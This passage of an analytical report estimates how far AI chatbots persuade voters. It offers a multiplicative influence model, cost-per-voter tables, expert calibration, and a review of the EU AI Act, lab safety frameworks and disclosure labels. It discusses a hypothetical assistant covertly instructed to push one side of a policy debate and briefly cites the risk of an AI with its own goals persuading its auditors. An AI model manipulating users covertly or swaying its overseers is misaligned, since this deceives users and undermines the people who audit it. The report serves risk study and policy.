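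There is little support for the fear that tailoring AI messages to each person's traits, known as microtargeting, makes them much more persuasive. Stafford quotes one paper's warning that generative AI could create a "highly scalable 'manipulation machine'" aimed at individual vulnerabilities. The warning is correct about scale, since a language model can write a different message for every voter at little cost. However, *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* found that while most of its AI messages and conversations changed attitudes, there was no evidence that microtargeted messages did better than a single generic one. In the large British experiments, personalisation added less than half a point.

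Stafford also replotted data from the paper he was criticizing. Ratings of persuasiveness varied far more between people, and between advertisements, than tailoring could explain. A campaign would therefore gain more from testing its messages and using the best one for everybody than from tailoring them. These studies don't establish how persuasive a chatbot could be after months of private conversation with the same person, because it would have far more information than a voter's age, party or personality type.

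Reassuring forecasts should also be tested against results. In 2023, Simon, Altay and Mercier predicted that generative AI would not greatly increase the influence of misinformation. The midterms and the failed influence operations fit that prediction, but they would also fit an increase too small to detect. The prediction was about misinformation that has to compete for attention, so it has little bearing on voters who ask a chatbot for advice and get a wrong answer.

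It is too early to test a more recent prediction by Elon Musk. On October 19, 2026, he wrote that many people would "get one-shotted" by highly persuasive superintelligences, meaning roughly that a single attempt would win them over. The third-person effect is unlikely to explain this forecast, because Musk added that "I might be one of them".

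## How to correct a threat model

Nobody has measured how accurately AI safety researchers predict persuasion, so there is no known error to subtract from their estimates. Halving every expert estimate of AI's influence to allow for the third-person effect would improve some estimates and worsen others. A better method is to split each estimate into parts, use measurements where they exist, and test the experts' judgment on the rest.

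### Why a flat discount does not work

Suppose three analysts each predict that a chatbot campaign will win 10,000 votes. The first has doubled her estimate of the persuasion effect because she thinks voters are gullible. The second has applied a laboratory result to everyone on the campaign's list, although only one person in a hundred will reply. The third is right. Halving all three predictions corrects the first, leaves the second fifty times too high, and makes the third half as large as it should be.

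The evidence doesn't show that most experts resemble the first analyst. Forecasters overestimated the effects of campaign messages but underestimated the effect of climate articles on sceptics' beliefs. We also can't use an expert's self-other gap to decide how large the discount should be, since the same gap is compatible with a large error about the public or none.

A discount can also correct for a bias the estimate doesn't have. If an analyst takes her persuasion estimate from a large experiment, that number doesn't depend on her opinion of voters, so the third-person effect hasn't distorted it.

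### The five inputs

An analyst can estimate the influence of a persuasion campaign by multiplying five numbers:

influence = N × e × p × r × c

- **N** is the number of people targeted.
- **e** is exposure, the share of them who receive the message and attend to it.
- **p** is the persuasion effect, here the share of those people whose choice the message changes.
- **r** is persistence, the share of that effect that remains when it matters, such as on election day.
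- **c** is the consequence of each lasting change, such as a vote or a sum of money.

The product is the influence of a campaign that somebody actually runs. A threat model also needs the probability that somebody will run it.

*A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) makes a similar division. It uses the political scientist John Zaller's idea that a voter must "receive" a message (exposure) before they can "accept" it (the persuasion effect). Most experiments measure only the persuasion effect, because they pay people to receive the message.

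All the inputs to a threat model must describe the same people. Voters who reply to a campaign's text may already support its candidate, in which case an effect measured on paid study participants would overstate the effect on them. A threat model also needs separate evidence about the consequence, because *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* found that effects on opinion did not predict effects on signing a petition.

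The persuasion effect also depends on what would have happened without the chatbot. Tappin, in *Are AI Chatbots Harmful or Beneficial?*, points out that a campaign without a chatbot might have sent the same people an email, an advertisement or a canvasser. The chatbot's effect is smaller when compared with one of these than with no message. A threat model of what AI adds should therefore subtract the influence the campaign would have had anyway, which is zero if the campaign could not otherwise have afforded to contact these people.

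### What it costs to persuade a voter

Chen and colleagues used the two steps to estimate the cost of persuading one voter. In their first experiment, a conversation with the chatbot Claude 3.5 Sonnet and a three-minute video of a teacher each raised support for letting illegal immigrants pay in-state college tuition by about 13 percentage points, of which about 5 remained a month later. The researchers took 5 points as the lasting effect and worked out what a campaign would pay to get someone to watch the video or talk to the chatbot.

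| Method | Cost per contact | Lasting effect assumed | Cost per persuaded voter |
|---|---|---|---|
| YouTube advertisement that viewers can't skip | $0.05 | 0.05 points | $100 |
| Chatbot, advertised on Meta's platforms | $3.68 | 5 points | $74 |
| Chatbot, advertised on Meta's platforms with a $1 reward | $2.64 | 5 points | $53 |
| Chatbot, with participants paid through Prolific | $2.39 | 5 points | $48 |

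The last column is the cost per contact divided by the effect. For the advertisement, that is $0.05 divided by 0.0005. (Hedrih (2026), in *Are AI chatbots a threat to democracy?*, gives the upper figure for chatbots as $75 in the published version.)

The advertisement's assumed effect is a hundred times smaller than the chatbot's because Chen and colleagues discounted only the advertisement. They asked 12 academics and campaign practitioners what share of the experimental effect would remain in a real YouTube campaign. The answers ranged from 1% to 60%, with a median of 14%. They used the lowest answer, 1%, partly because experts tend to overestimate persuasion. For the chatbot, they assumed that the whole effect would remain, which they acknowledge may be too generous.

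Under these assumptions, the advertisement's cost per persuaded voter is $1 divided by the share of the effect that survives. With the median answer of 14%, that is about $7, far less than any of the chatbot methods. The advertisement is the cheapest method in the table if more than about 2% of the effect survives. Which method looked cheaper therefore depended on a discount meant to offset experts' overconfidence.

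The number of voters a campaign could reach doesn't depend on the discount in the same way. Prolific has about 110,000 active users in the United States, so talking to all of them would win about 5,500 votes. Of the 8,253 people who saw the Meta advertisement with the reward, 73 wrote at least two messages in a conversation. At that rate, showing it to 130 million adults would win about 57,000 votes. A month of YouTube advertising could reach 42 million people and win 21,000 votes even with the 1% assumption, or about 290,000 with 14%.

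These costs limit what an outsider can do with a given budget. They don't apply to a company that already runs a popular chatbot, because it doesn't have to pay or recruit its users.

### Exposure and persuasiveness

Doubling a message's exposure doubles its total influence, and so does doubling its persuasive effect. *For Digital Mass Persuasion, Exposure Matters More Than Persuasiveness* argues that exposure deserves more attention because it varies far more. Popular content often reaches tens or hundreds of times as many people as typical content, but the best messages are rarely tens of times more persuasive than average ones. A widely seen message of average persuasiveness will therefore usually have more influence than a very persuasive one that few people see.

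Tappin applies this to chatbots, which may get the attention of far fewer people than a 30-second advertisement does. The following two cases show how much this can matter, using assumed inputs chosen to be roughly consistent with the available evidence.

### A text campaign to a million voters

If a campaign's chatbot texts a million voters a few weeks before an election, three reports suggest that about one in a hundred will have a conversation with it. Wisconsin Public Radio reported that the group Defend Our Courts used an AI assistant to text more than 1.1 million undecided voters in Wisconsin, and that over 10,000 responded. In WNYC's *Some are raising ethical concerns about political text messages using AI*, a partner at the texting firm Vector Political reports 20,000 to 30,000 conversations from 2.5 million texts. Tadepalli cites a reply rate of 1.7%.

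The range around that 1% has to be wide. The Vector Political partner also said 5–10% of people respond, which may be because the firm sends each person several texts. But only 10–20% of those who respond exchange ten or more texts, and a reply of "stop" doesn't count as a conversation.

| Input | Low | Best guess | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exposure | 0.2% | 1% | 5% |
| Persuasion effect on vote choice | 2 points | 4 points | 8 points |
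| Persistence until election day | 33% | 50% | 75% |
| Consequence: share who vote | 50% | 60% | 72% |

With the best guesses, 400 of the 10,000 people who have a conversation change their choice. On election day, 200 still hold the new preference, and 120 of them vote.

Multiplying all the low guesses gives 7 votes, and multiplying all the high ones gives 2,160. Both are too extreme, because four independent guesses are unlikely to be wrong in the same direction. For a product, a better way to combine the ranges is to work with ratios. The high guesses are 5, 2, 1.5 and 1.2 times the best guesses, and the low guesses are smaller by about the same ratios. The combined ratio F comes from squaring the logarithms, adding them and taking the square root:

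ln F = √(ln² 5 + ln² 2 + ln² 1.5 + ln² 1.2) ≈ 1.81

F is therefore about 6, and the range is about 20 to 730 votes. Even 730 votes would decide only a very close election.

Exposure accounts for nearly four-fifths of the sum under the square root. If the campaign learned the exact level of exposure, the ratio would fall from 6.1 to 2.3, compared with only 5.3 if it learned the exact persuasion effect. An official who wants a better estimate of this threat should ask texting firms for their response rates before paying for another persuasion experiment.

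The third-person effect would cause only a limited error here. An analyst who thinks voters are twice as easy to persuade as they are would predict 240 votes instead of 120, whereas one who leaves out exposure would predict 12,000.

### An assistant with 50 million users

Suppose that 50 million adults in a country use the same AI assistant, and that its maker secretly instructs it to argue for one side of an economic policy debate whenever the subject comes up. Kalla found that a covert chatbot of this kind moved opinion by 1 percentage point in eight weeks, and 1 percent of 50 million is 500,000 people.

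This calculation has no separate figure for exposure because Kalla averaged over everyone who had the covert chatbot, including people who never mentioned the policy. The 1-point average already accounts for exposure, so multiplying by an exposure rate would count it twice.

If half the effect lasts until an election, 250,000 people still hold a changed opinion. Few of them will vote differently because of one economic policy. If one in ten does, the assistant has changed 25,000 votes, but the one-in-ten figure is a guess not based on any experiment.

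The company knows its number of users, so the uncertainty about how many people change their opinion comes almost entirely from the persuasion effect. The rough margin of error given earlier runs from −0.05 to 0.12 standard deviations, or about −1.5 to 3.5 percentage points at Kalla's conversion rate. The method of ratios fails here because the range includes zero, so we multiply both ends by 50 million directly. The assistant might move 1.75 million people in the intended direction, or 750,000 in the opposite one. Unlike Kalla's chatbot, an assistant that pushed everybody the same way would direct many of its arguments at people who already agreed, and might convert fewer.

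The text campaign's chatbot is four times as persuasive as the assistant, yet the assistant changes the opinions of more than a thousand times as many people. The expert's view of the public therefore matters much more when estimating the assistant's effect. An expert who thinks people are three times as easy to persuade as they really are would add a million people to that estimate.

The two threats also differ in likelihood. Campaigns already use chatbots to text voters, but the assistant's maker would have to risk its reputation, and an employee might reveal the instructions. If an analyst puts the chance that the maker takes that risk at 1% a year, the expected number of people moved is 5,000 a year, although the real number would be either none or something like half a million. A threat model should give the probability and the size separately, since the 5,000 figure alone would make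 the threat look like a minor problem that happens every year.

### Calibrating the experts

Some inputs have not been measured directly, so analysts must ask experts to estimate them. Analysts can test how far to trust these estimates by having the same experts predict the results of completed but unpublished experiments. The experts should see the messages, the questions and a description of the participants, but not the results.

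The numbers in this example are invented. An expert predicts how far five AI conversations moved opinion, in points on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Experiment | Predicted effect (x) | Measured effect (y) |
|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 3 |
| B | 8 | 6 |
| C | 12 | 5 |
| D | 16 | 8 |
| E | 20 | 8 |

The average prediction is 12 and the average result is 6. The next step is to regress the results on the predictions, which means finding the straight line that comes closest to the five pairs. The slope is the sum of the products of the two sets of deviations from their averages, divided by the sum of the squared deviations of the predictions. Here that is 48 divided by 160, or 0.3. The line must pass through the two averages, so its starting height is 6 − 0.3 × 12 = 2.4. The corrected estimate is therefore

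corrected effect = 2.4 + 0.3 × prediction

If the expert now predicts 15 points for a new conversation, the line lowers that to 6.9, but it would raise a prediction of 2 points to 3.0. Statisticians call this pull towards the middle shrinkage. Halving every prediction would have got the average right in this example, but it would have lowered the prediction of 2 points to 1, making it less accurate.

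The slope and the starting height describe different errors. A perfectly calibrated expert would have a slope of 1 and a starting height of 0. A slope of 1 with a starting height of −6 means that only the average is wrong, by 6 points. A slope near 0 means that the expert's predictions contain almost no information, so the best estimate is the average result of similar experiments. The political practitioners whom Broockman and colleagues tested would probably have a slope near 0.

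Five experiments are too few for a reliable correction. The usual formula gives a 95% range of about 3 to 11 points for the corrected estimate of 6.9, and the true slope could be anywhere from about 0 to 0.6. Twenty or thirty experiments would be much better. Fitting one line to a panel's average predictions would also help, because the ranking of effects tends to be more accurate in average predictions than in individual ones.

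The set of experiments has to include the failures. If it contains only studies that worked, the results will be too high, and the line will make the experts look better calibrated than they are. The line also applies only to cases like the ones used to fit it. An expert who accurately predicts the effects of nine-minute conversations may not be able to predict the effects of months of daily use, or how many people will be exposed. The text campaign would need a separate test in which experts predict response rates.

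### Asking about oneself, colleagues and the public

The regression corrects an overestimate whatever its cause. The same questionnaire should include the three questions proposed earlier, about the public, the average colleague and the expert personally, to find out whether the self-other gap contributes to the overestimate.

The colleague question provides a check that needs no experiment. As with Douglas and Sutton's classmates, the true average is the same for both groups, so the average self-estimate should be close to the average estimate for colleagues. If the experts expect to move by 2 points themselves but expect their colleagues to move by 6, at least one of those averages must be wrong.

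The organizers could then let the experts take part in some of the experiments before they see the results. Comparing the experts' measured average with the predicted 2 and 6 would show whether they had underestimated their own susceptibility or overestimated one another's. The predictions need to come first because people who have just talked to a chatbot tend to misremember what they used to think.

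None of these answers should change the corrected estimate for the public. If the line already turns a prediction of 15 points into 6.9, subtracting more because the expert has a wide gap would correct the same error twice. The gap is useful for deciding what each expert needs. Experts who underestimate only AI's effect on themselves need safeguards for their own use of AI, and those who overestimate its effect on the public need to see more experimental results.

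### When to act

Caution is reasonable when the harm could be severe, but it should affect the decision about what to do rather than the probability estimate. If an analyst doubles a 1% risk to be safe, and her manager and then a minister each double it again, the estimate becomes 8% and nobody can recover the original figure.

There is a simple rule for keeping the two apart. Let P be the corrected probability of the harm, L the loss if it happens, and C the cost of a precaution that would prevent it. The precaution is worth taking if the expected loss exceeds its cost, P × L > C, which is the same as

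P > C / L

If the precaution works only a share s of the time, the threshold rises to C / (s × L).

Suppose outside audits of an assistant's hidden instructions cost $10 million a year and catch half of all attempts at covert persuasion, and a successful attempt does $1 billion of damage. The audits are worth paying for if the probability of a successful attempt without them is above 10 / (0.5 × 1,000), or 2% a year. If experts put the probability at 8% and calibration reduces it to 4%, the audits are still worth paying for, so the experts would have recommended the right policy despite being badly biased. If calibration reduces it to 1%, the audits are not worth paying for unless the damage would exceed $2 billion.

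Caution should be reflected in the choice of L. Someone who regards a stolen election as far worse than $1 billion of damage should use a larger L, which lowers the threshold, and should say so in order that others can disagree. The cost C should include more than money. A rule that made assistants refuse to discuss politics would prevent some manipulation, but voters would lose a source of facts, and people who believe conspiracy theories would lose conversations that might have changed their minds.

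The probability in this rule is the chance of the harm itself, which is usually smaller than the chance that someone attempts it. If the harm is a changed election result, the text campaign causes it only if it moves more votes than the margin. The analyst needs the whole range from 20 to 730 votes, not just the best guess of 120, because the high end contributes much of the danger.

The rule works less well for catastrophes. If L is enormous, even a probability of one in a million can exceed the threshold, and no set of persuasion experiments can test whether an expert's one in a million should be one in a billion. In such cases, precautions that are cheap or useful anyway are a sensible place to start.

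### Analysts and officials as targets

A threat model that covers only "the public" leaves out the people who write it. They are few, but they use AI assistants at work, and each of their decisions can affect millions of people. Of the five inputs, N is tiny for this group, while e and c are very high.

A small effect on individual voters can change the outcome of a close vote. For example, a committee of nine might be about to reject a bill by five votes to four. All five opponents use the same assistant to summarize the evidence, and its summaries have a 5% chance of changing each opponent's vote. If these chances are independent, the probability that at least one opponent switches and the bill passes is 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23%. Getting the opponents to see the summaries is not an obstacle, because they asked for them.

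Hackenburg and colleagues also warn that an AI system with its own goals could persuade the people who audit it. Auditors have to read what the system writes, so exposure is again nearly complete.

Knowing the subject may protect officials from AI persuasion less than they would expect. In the experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, AI's lead over human persuaders was 7.0 points among people who knew relatively little about the issue and 5.4 points among those who knew more. People also tend to miss changes in their own opinions, so an official's impression that a chatbot has not influenced her is poor evidence that it hasn't.

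An analyst can write down her estimate and her reasons before consulting an AI assistant and compare them with what she thinks afterwards, since written records are more reliable than memory. An agency could also randomly assign half its analysts to assess a threat without AI. If the two halves reached different conclusions on average, the assistant would be the likely cause, although the experiment wouldn't show which half was right. Agencies should be especially careful when the assistant comes from the company they are assessing.

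Leaving officials out makes a threat model too optimistic. A flat discount for the third-person effect would make it more optimistic still.

### More capable models

Inputs from past experiments describe the AI models that researchers tested, so an estimate of the persuasion effect can go out of date quickly. On the question about college tuition, the chatbot's effect rose from about 13 percentage points in the 2025 paper by Chen, Kalla and others to 20.3 in the 2026 paper by Chen and colleagues, which tested newer models. Better models may not explain the whole increase, since the chatbots also wrote more than twice as much per conversation. But an analyst still using the 2025 figure a year later would have underestimated the effect by about a third.

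An analyst can extrapolate from computing power when models are trained in similar ways. Vargiu and Nai cite an increase of 1.6 points for each tenfold increase in computing power, so a hundredfold increase would add about 3 points, which is modest compared with the uncertainty about exposure. This estimate assumes that nothing else changes, but the two versions of GPT-4o described earlier show that later training can matter just as much.

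Past effects are least useful when a new system persuades in a different way. An assistant that remembers years of conversations, speaks in a familiar voice or handles a user's email would differ from anything in these experiments, as would a system that was good at getting people's attention. The persuasion effect has limited room to grow, because nobody can move more than 100 points on a 100-point scale and many people already agree with any given position. But exposure in the text campaign could rise a hundredfold, from 1% to 100%. If AI systems became much better at starting conversations that people wanted to continue, the estimate of 120 votes would be far too low, even if the systems argued no better than today's.

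Experts who overestimated how persuasive current systems are may not overestimate future ones. A correction fitted to experiments with one generation of models can push a correct forecast about the next generation too low. Analysts should ask for separate estimates for current and future systems, apply the correction only to the estimates for current systems, and repeat the experiments when a major new model comes out. For future systems, they should widen the range instead of lowering the best guess. Widening the range can raise the estimated probability of severe harm even when the best guess stays the same, because severe harm usually requires an unusually large effect.

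## What laws and company frameworks assume, and what a correction would change

A better estimate of how easily AI changes people's minds matters for a policy only if the policy depended on the old estimate. Surveys give some indication of how much support for restrictions depends on a belief that other people are easy to influence. Laws and company frameworks can also depend on this belief, but several would make sense even if the public were much harder to persuade.

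### Who wants restrictions

The self-other gap predicts support for restrictions only weakly, with the correlations of .11 to .15 cited earlier. Even these can mislead, because the gap contains the rating of others. Suppose support for a ban correlates at .30 with the perceived effect on others, and the self-rating adds nothing. If the two ratings vary equally and correlate with each other at .28, the gap will still correlate with support:

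.30 × √((1 − .28) / 2) = .18

A researcher who looked only at the gap between people's ratings of themselves and of others might conclude that people want the ban because they feel superior, even though their self-ratings did not affect their support for it.

*Is the Third-Person Effect Real?* (2016) drew on 13 earlier studies with 6,414 participants and found that the perceived effect on others predicted attitudes to censorship better than the gap between perceived effects on others and on oneself. How easily people think the public can be influenced (O′ in the earlier notation) therefore matters most, and this rating also goes into a risk estimate.

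Studies of AI mostly agree. *Explaining public preferences for regulating Artificial Intelligence in election campaigns* (Rauchfleisch, Jungherr and Wuttke, 2025) reports a survey of 1,199 Americans and 1,200 Taiwanese in early 2024. Respondents rated from 1 to 7 how much political campaigns influence them, how much campaigns influence voters in general, and how much they supported regulating campaigns' use of AI. In the United States, each extra point of perceived influence on others was associated with 0.31 points more support for regulation, and each extra point of perceived influence on oneself with 0.08 points less. This fits the third-person effect, though the association with perceived influence on oneself was small.

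In Taiwan, support was strongest among people who thought campaigns strongly influenced both others and themselves, so they may have seen AI in campaigns as a shared problem. The influence questions were about campaigns in general, so neither result shows how persuasive respondents thought AI was.

General worry about AI mattered at least as much. Each additional point of perceived risk from AI to the economy, the military and decision-making was associated with 0.34 points more support in the United States and 0.50 in Taiwan. In the Swiss survey of deepfakes, Vogler and colleagues found that the perceived effect on others had a standardized coefficient of .07, compared with .27 for perceived risk to the media and .25 for perceived risk to the economy. Perceived risk to politics made no difference once they controlled for the other risks.

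Outside AI, *Behind the third-person effect* found that paternalistic attitudes were the strongest predictor of support for censorship. Someone who thinks the state should protect people from bad influences may favor a ban however small the influence is, and correcting their estimate of it would not change their mind.

In a few studies, the self-rating mattered more. Guo and Johnson, in *Third-Person Effect and Hate Speech Censorship on Facebook*, found that American students supported censoring hate speech more if they thought it influenced them personally. Zhang, in *Perceived offensiveness to the self, not that to others*, surveyed 544 students and 727 other adults about sexual, alcohol-related and violent content. People who found the content offensive were more likely to want it censored, while their beliefs about whether it offended others mattered much less or not at all. A politician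 might therefore want to ban AI propaganda because they find it repellent, even if they don't think it works.

*When it affects me* (Kim, 2026) reports that, among 400 South Koreans surveyed in August 2020, the perceived influence of COVID-19 misinformation on others did not by itself predict support for regulating it. That conclusion rests on a coefficient of −0.09, which applies to people who rated the influence on themselves at 0, but the scale ran from 1 to 5. Among people with average self-ratings, each extra point of perceived influence on others went with 0.30 points more support. The increase was 0.48 points among those with high self-ratings and 0.11 among those with low ones, though the latter could be due to chance. The link between perceived influence on others and support for regulation was therefore weakest among people who thought the misinformation affected them little, the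 opposite of what the third-person effect would suggest.

Feeling more capable than others can also be associated with less support for regulation. Chung, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *I see a double-edged sword*, surveyed 1,004 Americans about ChatGPT. Respondents who rated themselves further above others at using it critically, ethically and efficiently were less supportive of government regulation and more supportive of teaching people to use it. If AI experts resemble these respondents, a sense of superiority could lead them to recommend educating the public instead of regulating companies.

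### An experiment on beliefs about voters

Nearly all of this evidence is correlational. *Partisan self-interest is an important driver for people's support for the regulation* (Baum, Meissner and Krasnova, 2021) reports one of the few experiments, which surveyed 1,549 American Republicans and Democrats about online political advertisements aimed at particular groups of voters. Respondents from each party rated the advertisements as more influential on the other party than on their own. On a scale from 1 to 5, Republicans rated the influence at 3.20 on Democrats and 2.83 on Republicans, while Democrats rated it at 3.41 on Republicans and 2.94 on Democrats.

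The researchers then told a random half of the participants that such advertisements on Facebook had raised Republican turnout in 2016 but had no effect on Democrats. Republicans who were told this supported regulation 0.15 standard deviations less than other Republicans did. Democrats' support did not change, perhaps because they already believed the claim.

Republicans who learned that the advertisements worked on voters like themselves became less keen on restricting them. They seem to have cared about which side gained, since concern for gullible voters would have made them more keen on restrictions. The effect was small and only just statistically significant (p = .04), and it was no longer significant among those who trusted the information. But it suggests that lawmakers who learn that AI persuades voters may consider which party's voters it persuades before deciding whether to regulate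 it.

### The EU's ban and its code of practice

Since February 2025, Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act has banned AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behavior. This ban applies only if the technique seriously impairs people's ability to make an informed decision, leads them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. The article also bans systems that exploit people's age, disability, or social or economic situation in harmful ways.

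To enforce the ban, a regulator needs evidence about a particular technique and the people it harms or is likely to harm, not about how easily the average citizen changes their mind. A chatbot that used accurate facts to move opinion on a tax by 10 points would probably be legal, while one that tricked a few hundred confused pensioners out of their savings would be illegal even if everyone else ignored it.

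The third-person effect could also weaken enforcement if people underestimate AI's influence on themselves. People who don't notice that an AI has influenced them won't complain about it, so a regulator who waits for complaints will hear about obvious swindles more often than about gradual influence. The regulator will need to test systems to find what complaints miss.

The Act also requires companies that develop the most advanced general-purpose models to manage "systemic risks", or risks of large-scale harm. A code of practice from July 2025 sets out one way to comply, which the experts who led the drafting of its safety chapter describe as voluntary on artificialintelligenceact.eu. According to CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, companies that follow the code must always assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; loss of control; cyberattacks;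 and harmful manipulation. They estimate the likelihood and severity of each risk and reduce it until it is acceptable. They must also write scenarios of how the harm could happen in the real world, according to ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025).

The code lists harmful manipulation as a risk regardless of the evidence about how easily the public is persuaded. It describes this risk as the strategic distortion of beliefs or behavior, and mentions large populations and high-stakes decision-makers as targets. A company could find that its model is very persuasive in conversation and still judge the risk acceptable if few people have such conversations in its scenarios. Companies have to guess at some of the inputs to those scenarios, so a mistaken view of the public can affect the results.

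The safety chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) covers companies as providers of models, not of the systems built on them. This makes exposure harder to estimate. A model's persuasiveness can be measured before release, but the number of people it reaches depends on the products that use it, which might include both a tax calculator and a campaign's texting service.

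### What OpenAI and Google DeepMind decided

In December 2023, OpenAI published the first version of its Preparedness Framework, which sets out how it tests models for severe risks. Persuasion was one of four risks it tracked, and it rated models on a scale from low to critical. A model rated critical for persuasion could convince almost anyone to act against their own interests. The scale measured ability, so a model could move up it without changing anyone's mind outside a test.

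OpenAI removed persuasion from its tracked risks in April 2025. It had decided to track only risks that met several conditions, including that the harm be severe, on the scale of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, and that it be sudden or irreversible. OpenAI said it would address persuasion through its rules for how models behave, limits on using its products for political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse.

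Someone could support this decision to stop tracking persuasion even if they thought chatbots persuade people easily, because they might believe the damage would be gradual and reversible. The fading effects measured since then give that view some support, but an election held before the effects fade can't be rerun. Investigations can also miss persuasion because they begin with conduct that somebody has noticed, such as a network of fake accounts. When AI beat champion debaters in 2026, a company that had stopped tracking persuasion had no threshold to compare the result against.

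Google DeepMind, by contrast, added harmful manipulation to the "critical capability levels" in its Frontier Safety Framework in September 2025. These are the points at which a model could cause severe harm without further safeguards. A model reaches the manipulation level if someone could misuse it to change beliefs and behavior systematically and substantially in high-stakes situations, and severe harm could reasonably result.

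The definition combines a model's ability in conversation with its effect on society. DeepMind can test the ability with experiments like the one by Akbulut and colleagues described earlier, but the effect depends on who would use the model and how many people would listen. The definition doesn't specify how many points a model must move opinion to reach the level, so two analysts could agree that a model moves opinion by 13 points and disagree about whether it has reached the level. The analyst with the lower opinion of the public might assume that many more people would listen or act.

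Other companies have to make the same judgment. A developer's *Safety Security Framework* (2025), for example, lists the same four main risks as the EU code.

### Labels and disclosures

The most common legal remedy is to tell people that they are dealing with AI. Article 50 of the AI Act has required this of chatbots since August 2, 2026. The evidence suggests that disclosure does little to protect people from persuasion.

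In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, 1,601 Americans read a message by GPT-4o about one of four policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. The researchers told some participants that an expert AI had written it, told others that a human policy expert had, and gave the rest no information about the author. Support for the policy rose by an average of 9.7 points, with no significant difference between the groups. In the AI group, 94.6% believed the label. The researchers chose policies on which few people had firm views, so a label might work differently on abortion or immigration.

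*Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* tested a label on a chatbot in the week before Article 50 took effect. The label appeared on a card before the conversation and on a banner throughout. Opinion moved by 13.1 points with the label and 12.6 without it, and the researchers could rule out a difference larger than 3.7 points. Participants learned little from the label, since 98–99% in every group said afterwards that they had talked with an AI. Almost 30% of those who saw no label remembered seeing one.

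Telling people about the chatbot's goal and instructions halved its effect. The reduction appeared on all 60 policy issues in the experiment, and people argued back more. They also thought worse of the campaign and supported stronger penalties against it, so campaigns have a reason not to disclose their intentions unless the law requires it.

The EU's regulation on political advertising, Regulation 2024/900, requires advertisements to name their sponsors, but it does not cover chatbots. Extending this requirement to chatbots would help only where the operator tells the truth. A foreign government running a covert campaign would break the rule, so regulators would need a way to check chatbots' instructions.

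### A short warning about AI persuasion

A general warning doesn't need the operator's cooperation. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (Orchinik and Rand, 2026) reports two experiments with 3,208 Americans. Before talking with a chatbot, some participants read a few sentences explaining that language models can make mistakes, can be prompted to persuade or manipulate, and may present only one side of an issue.

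In the first experiment, GPT-4.1 argued about housing policy, and in the second, Grok 4.5 argued about one of 15 political questions. Some participants in the second experiment also learned which side the chatbot would take, but this did not protect them significantly more. The table shows how much each remedy changed the effect of the chatbot or message, compared with no label or warning.

| Study | Remedy | Change in effect, in points | Plausible range |
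|---|---|---|---|
| *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* | AI label on a text | +0.1 | −1.7 to +2.0 |
| *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* | AI label on a chatbot | +0.1 | −2.0 to +2.1 |
| *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* | The same label, plus intent and instructions | −6.8 | −9.2 to −4.4 |
| Orchinik and Rand, first experiment | General warning | −1.8 | −2.9 to −0.7 |
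| Orchinik and Rand, second experiment | General warning | −3.2 | −6.5 to +0.04 |
| Orchinik and Rand, second experiment | General warning, plus the chatbot's side | −3.5 | −6.9 to −0.1 |

Orchinik and Rand combine their results into a 48% reduction, which is only about 2 points because the effect was small to begin with. The percentage makes the reduction sound as large as the effect of disclosing intent, so a legislator comparing the two remedies should compare points as well.

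The remedies that worked all told people that the AI might have a motive. This fits the idea that people resist persuasion more when they recognize it. But warnings did not help in the writing experiments described earlier.

The warning also came immediately before the conversation, and nobody has shown that it still works after a month or after someone has seen it a hundred times. The warning did not significantly reduce trust in generative AI, but Orchinik and Rand did not test whether it also makes good arguments less persuasive. If a warning halved the effect of a chatbot that corrects false beliefs about vaccines, it would do harm as well as good.

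The self-other gap could create a further problem if the lessons are voluntary. *The (Un)desirable shield* (Wei, Pu and colleagues, 2026) reports an American survey of 2,373 people about warning labels on AI-generated disinformation. People who thought the labels affected others were more likely to support restrictions, while those who thought the labels affected them personally were more likely to take steps such as improving their own AI literacy. People who think such labels are for others may therefore vote for literacy lessons but not attend them.

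### What alarm costs

Warnings about AI can make people doubt things that are true. Altay and Acerbi cite several studies of this kind of harm. Ternovski and colleagues found that alarmist accounts of deepfakes made people more skeptical of real videos as well as fake ones. Hoes and colleagues found that reading about misinformation reduced trust in the news. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch raised the concern that too much attention to disinformation makes elections seem less fair and so reduces satisfaction with democracy.

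A small loss of trust in true information can outweigh a reduced belief in false information, because most people see far more true information than false. Suppose that 95 of every 100 news stories a person reads are true and 5 are false, and that a warning makes her 4 percentage points less likely to believe any story. On average, she will believe 0.2 fewer false stories and 3.8 fewer true ones. The warning would do more good than harm only if believing a false story were more than 19 times as damaging as not believing a true one, or if the warning also made her better at telling the two apart.

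Labels can do similar harm. Lin and Zhang tested AI labels on science texts with 433 people and found that a label made correct information less credible. If a hospital uses AI to draft accurate leaflets, a law that requires labels might make patients trust those leaflets less.

Alarm can also increase support for much broader restrictions. In *Artificial Intelligence in Election Campaigns* (2024), Americans who read about deceptive uses of AI in campaigns were more likely to want AI development stopped completely. Without that information, 39% of Republicans and 28% of Democrats supported a ban on AI. Readers may reasonably see deceptive campaigning as a sign that companies can't control their products, but a few fake campaign videos are weak evidence about whether medical AI research should continue.

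Understating the risk does harm too. If regulators believe AI hardly persuades anyone, nobody will check popular assistants for hidden instructions, and someone could use them to influence millions of users before anyone investigates. Officials who trust themselves to resist persuasion may let an assistant influence their decisions. Reassurance based on the average voter could leave the most vulnerable users unprotected.

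Reducing one of these costs doesn't have to mean accepting the other in full. Most of the harm from overstating the risk comes from what politicians, journalists and companies tell the public. A company can test its model for manipulation, and a regulator can audit an assistant, without telling people that others are gullible.

### Rules that survive a lower estimate

If experts accepted that the public is only half as easy to persuade as they had thought, they would revise their guesses, but measured effects would stay the same. The case for regulation would weaken mainly for rules that rest on a guess about the public.

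| Rule | Main reason for it | After the correction |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on harmful manipulative techniques | Harm to particular people | As strong as before |
| Telling users that they are talking to an AI | Honesty | As strong as before, since it hardly affects persuasion |
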